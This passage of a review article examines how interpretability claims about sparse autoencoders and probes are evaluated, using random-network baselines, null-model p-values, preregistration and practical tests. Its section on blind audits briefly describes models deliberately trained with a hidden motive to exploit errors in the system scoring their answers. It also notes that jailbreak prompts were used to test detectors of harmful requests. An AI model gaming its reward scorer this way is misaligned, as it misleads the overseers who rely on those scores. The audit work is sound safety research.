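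The criticism holds up best for probing. The probing score changed little as the limit on the directions tightened (0.659, 0.639, 0.637), and it was 0.669 with the directions completely frozen. The test is any-of-k matching with k = 73,728, since it picks the one feature that best separates examples of a concept from other examples. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

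Measurement noise makes the probing comparison harder to interpret. Chanin evaluated one SAE for the same layer of Gemma five times and calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For this probing test, the threshold was 0.035, which is larger than the gap of 0.03 in the abstract. The threshold is only 0.004 for a newer version of the test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, so that version would be a better test of the baselines. Neither threshold accounts for differences between training runs.

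Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and the data support that reading. A probing score near 0.7 is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions, but a large lead over the relevant baseline would be stronger evidence.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses random dictionaries to judge whether two training runs have found the same features. It finds that with limited compute, reconstruction can seem to have stopped improving while the similarity between runs is still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries.

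### A p-value from random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. Researchers create a number of null models, which lack the structure they claim to have found, and apply the complete method to each. They then calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (number of null models + 1)

Suppose a probe scores 82% on a trained network, and researchers repeat the analysis on 99 random networks. If two of them reach 82% or more, p is (1 + 2) / (99 + 1), or 0.03. If none do, p is 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 random networks.

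The formula counts the trained network as one more member of the group of null models. If the trained network were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would come first 1% of the time. Without the added 1s in the formula, p could be zero, which would imply certainty from a limited number of null models.

*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to BERT, using 100 random versions of the model. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random versions. At the usual 5% threshold, that means at least five of the 100 random models did as well as the trained one at each layer.

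BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The probes use the average activation over a whole text, and in a random network this average probably works much like a count of each word in the text. Words such as "terrible" are often enough to classify a review. A task that can't be solved from individual words would be a better test of what BERT has learned.

For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions. According to the paper, this does not mean that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of it is present in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the test measures only what the trained layers add.

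Testing several layers raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. BERT has twelve layers, and the simplest correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, requires a p below about 0.0042. With 100 null models the lowest possible p is 0.0099, so no layer could pass without increasing the number of null models to at least 239. Comparing the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each null model needs fewer null models and gives both the same number of chances to score well.

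The test takes little compute when each null model needs only a new probe, but much more when each needs a new SAE. One of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU, so training 99 like it would take about 50 days. Twenty null models are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

### Choosing the null model

The result of such a test depends on what the null models keep. Another experiment in *The Dead Salmons* tests whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, using null models that have random layers but keep the learned embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone accounts for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and a probe after all the random layers still accounts for about 38%. The trained model's final layers do significantly better.

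These null models keep their trained embeddings, which already contain some geographic information. They are suitable for testing whether the later layers add anything. To test whether the whole model has learned geography, researchers would have to randomise the embeddings too. That null model would be easier to beat, so a low p-value means little unless the paper specifies which null model it used.

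Some null models are too easy to beat. Probes trained on shuffled sentiment labels perform at chance, and even a random BERT does better than that. A random network can also be an unfair baseline if its weights are on a different scale from the trained network's. Heap and colleagues therefore matched the scale of the trained weights, and the SAE metrics of their random networks were then closer to the trained model's than the step-0 network's were.

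Other null models are impossible for some methods to beat. *The Dead Salmons* suggests rotating the activations randomly, which mixes the neurons but keeps all the information. This is a sensible control for a claim about individual neurons, because the rotation should remove a neuron's special role. But an ordinary linear probe can learn rotated weights and get the same score, so every null model would tie with the real one and p would be 1.

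A low p-value also doesn't single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If researchers set either component to zero, the other still produces the right output. Circuits with only A, only B, or both are therefore all perfectly faithful, and all three could easily beat random networks.

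Researchers can distinguish the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both by intervening on one component at a time. If they give the network an input of 0 but set A to 1, the output becomes 1, while the circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0. The circuit with only A fails when they set B to 1. Only the circuit with both components predicts the output correctly every time. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations.

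## Stricter, falsifiable criteria and their costs

Researchers often write that a model "represents" or "encodes" a concept when they have shown only that its activations predict the concept. They can fix this by weakening the wording or by running a test that supports the original claim.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with a ladder of claims from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request.

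| Rung | Example of a claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | These activations predict refusal | Recorded activations, for example with a probe |
| Intervention | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses | An experiment that changes them |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, this change would have made it refuse | An experiment, plus assumptions about what else stays the same |

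They collected 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, rated which rung each claim's method reaches and which rung its wording implies. The wording implied a higher rung than the method reached for 53.5% of the claims, usually by one rung. In a typical one-rung gap, researchers had replaced some components' activations, seen the behaviour change, and called the components "the circuit", which implies that no other set could produce the behaviour. For 12.4% of claims the gap was two rungs, for example when researchers reported a probing result as "the model encodes". Gaps were as common in the body of a paper as in the abstract, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

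The 53.5% headline rate also depends considerably on how the claims are scored. When seven language models rated the same claims using the same instructions, their rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a rate of 41.9% under those conditions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.66 for ratings of the methods but only 0.56 for ratings of the wording. Joshi and colleagues report that the wording ratings fell below the 0.6 threshold they had set before seeing the data.

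Much of the disagreement is probably over how to classify verbs. The raters' instructions put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the association rung. Under the checklist, a probing paper that uses "encodes" has no gap. When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that rested only on the word "the" or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0%. The raters also treated "may encode" as "encodes", and the 50 papers were not a random sample.

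Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The warning is fair, because an abstract can overstate a sound experiment. The rate estimates how often a reader who takes the wording literally could believe more than the experiment supports. In their checklist, researchers state what they measured, which alternatives they haven't ruled out, and which models and tasks the claim covers.

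### Inputs that could break an explanation

Careful wording helps only if the claim could still be proven false. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three criteria. They rate probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. They give SAEs the same "maybe" on those two criteria but rate them as not reproducible.

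They explain why prediction matters with an invented translation model. In its training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine Spanish "el doctor". The neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and more data of the same kind would fit both readings perfectly. A sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse would show which is right, because the two readings predict opposite results. The difference matters because only the "doctor" reading would mean that the model infers gender from a profession.

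Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built inputs of this kind on a large scale for *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering models towards them. They took 500 published descriptions of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models and had a language model write passages that express each concept. The model also wrote harder passages that use a related word in a different sense, such as a river bank when the concept is financial banks. A correctly described feature should be more active on the passages that express the concept than on those that don't.

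The score, AUROC, is the chance that a random passage with the concept ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The SAE features averaged 0.695. A much simpler method scored 0.942. It averages the model's activations on passages with the concept, subtracts the average on passages without it, and uses the difference as a direction.

The descriptions seem to have been the weak part. When Wu, Arora and colleagues ignored them and used labelled passages to pick the best feature for each concept, the average rose to 0.917. So the dictionary usually contained a feature that could detect the concept, but the published description belonged to a different one. However, a classifier that only counts the words in a passage, without using anything from inside the model, scored 0.914. It can exploit regularities in machine-written text, and the chosen SAE features may have done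 so too.

### Networks and data with known answers

Researchers can also plant the answer themselves and see whether a method finds it, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their artificial activations.

Their planted features were active independently of one another, unlike real concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers more realistic artificial data. One of its models has 16,384 known features, many of them arranged in trees. A feature lower in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent can't be active together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a cat.

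The benchmark also scores recovery more strictly, because it pairs each SAE feature with at most one true feature. Suppose the true features are dog, cat and car, at right angles to each other. An SAE has two near-copies of dog, with cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.93, and one feature halfway between cat and car, with a similarity of 0.7 to each. Matching each true feature to its most similar SAE feature gives an average similarity of 0.78, because the mixed feature counts for both cat and car. One-to-one pairing matches the spare copy of dog to either cat or car, and the average drops to 0.55.

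Chanin uses this data to test the scoring rules. He trains SAEs on it and checks whether a proxy score, such as how well single features match labelled concepts, rises as the SAEs recover the true features better. This check is impossible on a real language model because its true features are unknown.

Failure on data with planted features is more informative than success. The activations are built as sums of fixed directions, which is exactly the structure an SAE assumes. If an SAE fails even then, there is little reason to trust it on a real model. Success, however, may not carry over to other data. For example, the best SAE design in Korznikov and colleagues' tests recovered nearly all the features in one setup and fewer than half in the other.

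### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one group trains a hidden property into a real model and records what it did. Another team tries to find the property without knowing what it is, so it can't fit its explanation to the expected result. Its answer is then checked against the record. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this kind of test in the auditing game they set for an AI auditor.

They also had the auditor try without the natural language autoencoder. This comparison is essential because a good auditor may find the property just by talking to the model. Including unaltered models would be a further safeguard. Suppose a team examines five altered and five unaltered models and reports a hidden motive in all ten. It would score five out of five if the audit used only altered models, but its five false alarms show that it can't tell the two kinds apart. The organisers also need to decide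 beforehand how close a guess has to be to count as correct. For example, "The model flatters people" might or might not count if the hidden motive was to exploit errors in the system that scores the model's answers.

Audits have the same problem as planted data: a property that researchers trained in on purpose may leave clearer traces than one that arises by accident. Audits also take a lot of work, and each one tests only a few properties. A tool that helps find one motive in one model may not help with the next.

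### Simple baselines on practical tasks

A practical task has its own right answers, so researchers can compare an interpretability method with any other method that performs the task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the detection of harmful requests to test a falsifiable prediction. If SAE features resemble the concepts a model really uses, a detector built from a few of them should work well on new kinds of prompt. An ordinary linear probe uses all the activations, so it might pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

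Researchers trained detectors on activations from a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model comply. Some harmless prompts quoted harmful text but only asked the model to count its words. The final test used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

The linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Around 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probes on the new prompts. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse there, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. These results, along with similar ones from other groups, led Smith and colleagues to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

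In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with other classifiers on many datasets. The SAE probes won on some, but that alone is weak evidence, because almost any method will win a few by luck if there are enough datasets. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a pool of other methods improved the pool's performance, and found no consistent gain. In the blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline.

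The results for steering have partly reversed. To steer a model, researchers strengthen a feature and check whether the model starts to write about its concept. In *AxBench*, a judge gives each text three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of parameters, scored 0.615, and SAE features scored 0.165. Wu, Arora and colleagues suspected that poor feature descriptions partly explained the low SAE score.

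Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this suspicion in *Steering LLMs?* They matched features with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and kept only the best matches. Steering with these features and labels roughly matched LoRA on several sites, but it still performed worse than prompting.

This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well and that bad labels had hidden them, but weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA. The LoRA score comes from *AxBench*, whose concepts are harder. Prompting did better on the simpler Stack Exchange tags than on the *AxBench* concepts, so LoRA probably would have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected their features, while *AxBench* sampled concepts from the whole published list. They found that the judge had given a concept score of 0 to several texts that plainly matched the concept,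 so some of the low scores in both studies may be mistakes.

### Fixing the rule before the results

The strength of a test depends on how much more often true claims pass than false ones. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), a paper about generative AI in science, centers on this ratio. One of its examples is software that uses brain activity to reconstruct what a person saw. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, because the image generator fills in the details. The ratio is 1.06, so a realistic picture is almost no evidence that the reconstruction is genuine. If the test is instead to pick the right image out of 100, genuine reconstructions might succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, for a ratio of 90.

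Even a strict test can become weak if researchers try several analyses and report only the best. Suppose a true claim passes an analysis 90% of the time and a false one 2%, so a true claim is 45 times as likely to pass. If researchers try 20 independent analyses, a false claim passes at least one of them 33% of the time, because 1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33. A true claim can't pass more than 100% of the time, so it is now only about 3 times as likely to pass. Interpretability researchers have many analyses to choose from because they can vary the layer, the number of candidates, the categories that count as a match, the threshold and the metric, and every variant may be reasonable.

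Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results, reduces the 20 attempts to one. If a search over layers is necessary, researchers can register the search and run the null control through all of it. Kamitani and Shirakawa stress including the selection step in the control because otherwise it would measure the 2% chance of a false positive in one attempt rather than the 33% chance across all 20.

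Fixing a rule in advance also stops researchers from changing the pass mark after seeing the results. Joshi and colleagues' alpha of 0.56 might have passed if they had chosen the standard afterwards. But preregistration doesn't remove clues from the test passages or make a rule that passes everything any stricter.

### One claim in testable form

The hypothetical claim "70% of features are interpretable" is unfalsifiable as stated, because its defenders could answer any counterexample by changing what counts as a feature or as interpretable. The table shows one way to define both terms before the test.

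| Part of the claim | What the researchers register |
|---|---|
| Population | All features of one named SAE that are active in at least 40 of a million passages. They test 400 at random, and a feature without an explanation fails. |
| Match | A judge sees only the explanation and sorts 40 passages. It must accept at least 16 of 20 active ones, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and reject at least 16 of 20 inactive ones chosen to resemble them. |
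| Null control | The same test with the explanations shuffled among the features. At most 5% may pass. |
| Held-out test | Features and passages that nobody used to write the explanations or adjust the rule. |
| Pass mark | More than 295 of the 400 features pass. |
| Refuting result | Fewer than 265 pass. |

The match has two conditions because a single average would let a good score on one kind of passage, active or inactive, hide a poor score on the other. An explanation that is too narrow should fail on the active passages, and one that is too broad should fail on the similar inactive ones. A judge flipping a coin would meet both conditions less than once in 25,000 attempts.

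The two limits allow for chance variation in the sample. If exactly 70% of all features would pass, a sample of 400 would contain 280 passing features on average, with fewer than 265 about 5% of the time and more than 295 about 5% of the time. Any result from 265 to 295 is inconclusive, and the researchers would need a larger sample.

A high rate in the null control would mean that the test can't support the claim, not that the claim is false. The researchers would then have to repair the test and start again with new features. To show that the model learned these features in training, they would also need a comparison with an SAE trained on a random network, since simple features in that SAE can have true explanations too.

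The remaining claim, narrower than the original, is that at least 70% of the reasonably common features in one SAE have explanations that let a judge tell active passages from similar inactive ones. This is still a claim about association and doesn't establish what the model does with the features. It also excludes rare features, so the paper should report what share of the dictionary they make up.

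### What strict tests reject

The rule in the table could easily reject true explanations. If every explanation were correct and the judge sorted each passage correctly 90% of the time, about 92% of the features would pass. At 80% accuracy, only 40% would pass, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that they had refuted the claim. They would first have to measure the judge's accuracy on features whose meaning they know.

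A concept may also be spread over several features. If one feature fires on most dogs but not poodles, and another fires only on poodles, the explanation "dogs" fails for both, even though the SAE has captured the concept. Smith and colleagues raise a related possibility about their own negative result, that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe succeeds by combining many other concepts. In that case, the SAE could be working as intended and still do worse than the probe.

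Strict criteria also reject features that represent patterns people have no word for but might be able to recognise in examples. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to invent new words for these patterns.

Practical tests have the opposite weakness, because a method can win without explaining anything about the model. Prompting won the steering comparison in *AxBench*, yet it makes no claim about the model's internals. Researchers also disagree about what successful steering proves. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that if strengthening a feature makes the model write about baseball, this confirms "baseball" as the feature's true label. Joshi and colleagues would accept only that the feature can be used to control the model. The feature's direction may combine several concepts, or affect the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The more cautious view seems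 right, given the example of the carry in Llama.

### Lenient rules as a first filter

Strict tests also take time, and they require a definite hypothesis, which researchers may not have at the start of a project. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains much of the conflicting evidence about SAEs, because most of the negative results come from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted. SAEs may be much better at suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

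Smith and colleagues got a useful lead from a loose method during their otherwise disappointing project. SAE features drew their attention to formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as prompts that ended in brackets, which a detector could have learned instead of harmful intent. The researchers could easily confirm this by checking the prompts, so the features didn't need accurate names to be useful. Simpler tools might have found the same flaw, as Kantamneni and colleagues report for similar problems.

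The best argument for lenient rules is that a later test can catch a false lead, but nobody goes back to a true one that the first test rejected. Suppose 100 of an SAE's 10,000 features are relevant to an investigation. A quick, lenient filter keeps 95% of the relevant features and 20% of the others, which leaves 95 relevant features among 2,075. A slower, strict test then passes 80% of the relevant ones and 1% of the rest, leaving 76 relevant features and about 20 false ones. Using the strict test alone would have yielded 80 relevant features and 99 false ones, and researchers would have had to run it on all 10,000 features instead of 2,075.

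The calculation assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. If they share a judge or a set of passages, a false explanation that passes the filter will often pass the strict test too, and more than 20 false features will survive. The filter's pass rate is also weak evidence of how many features are relevant, since fewer than one in twenty of the features it keeps are. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept exploratory work as long as researchers don't present its results as confirmed. For a two-stage search, that means reporting the filter's output as a shortlist and taking the headline rate from the strict test.
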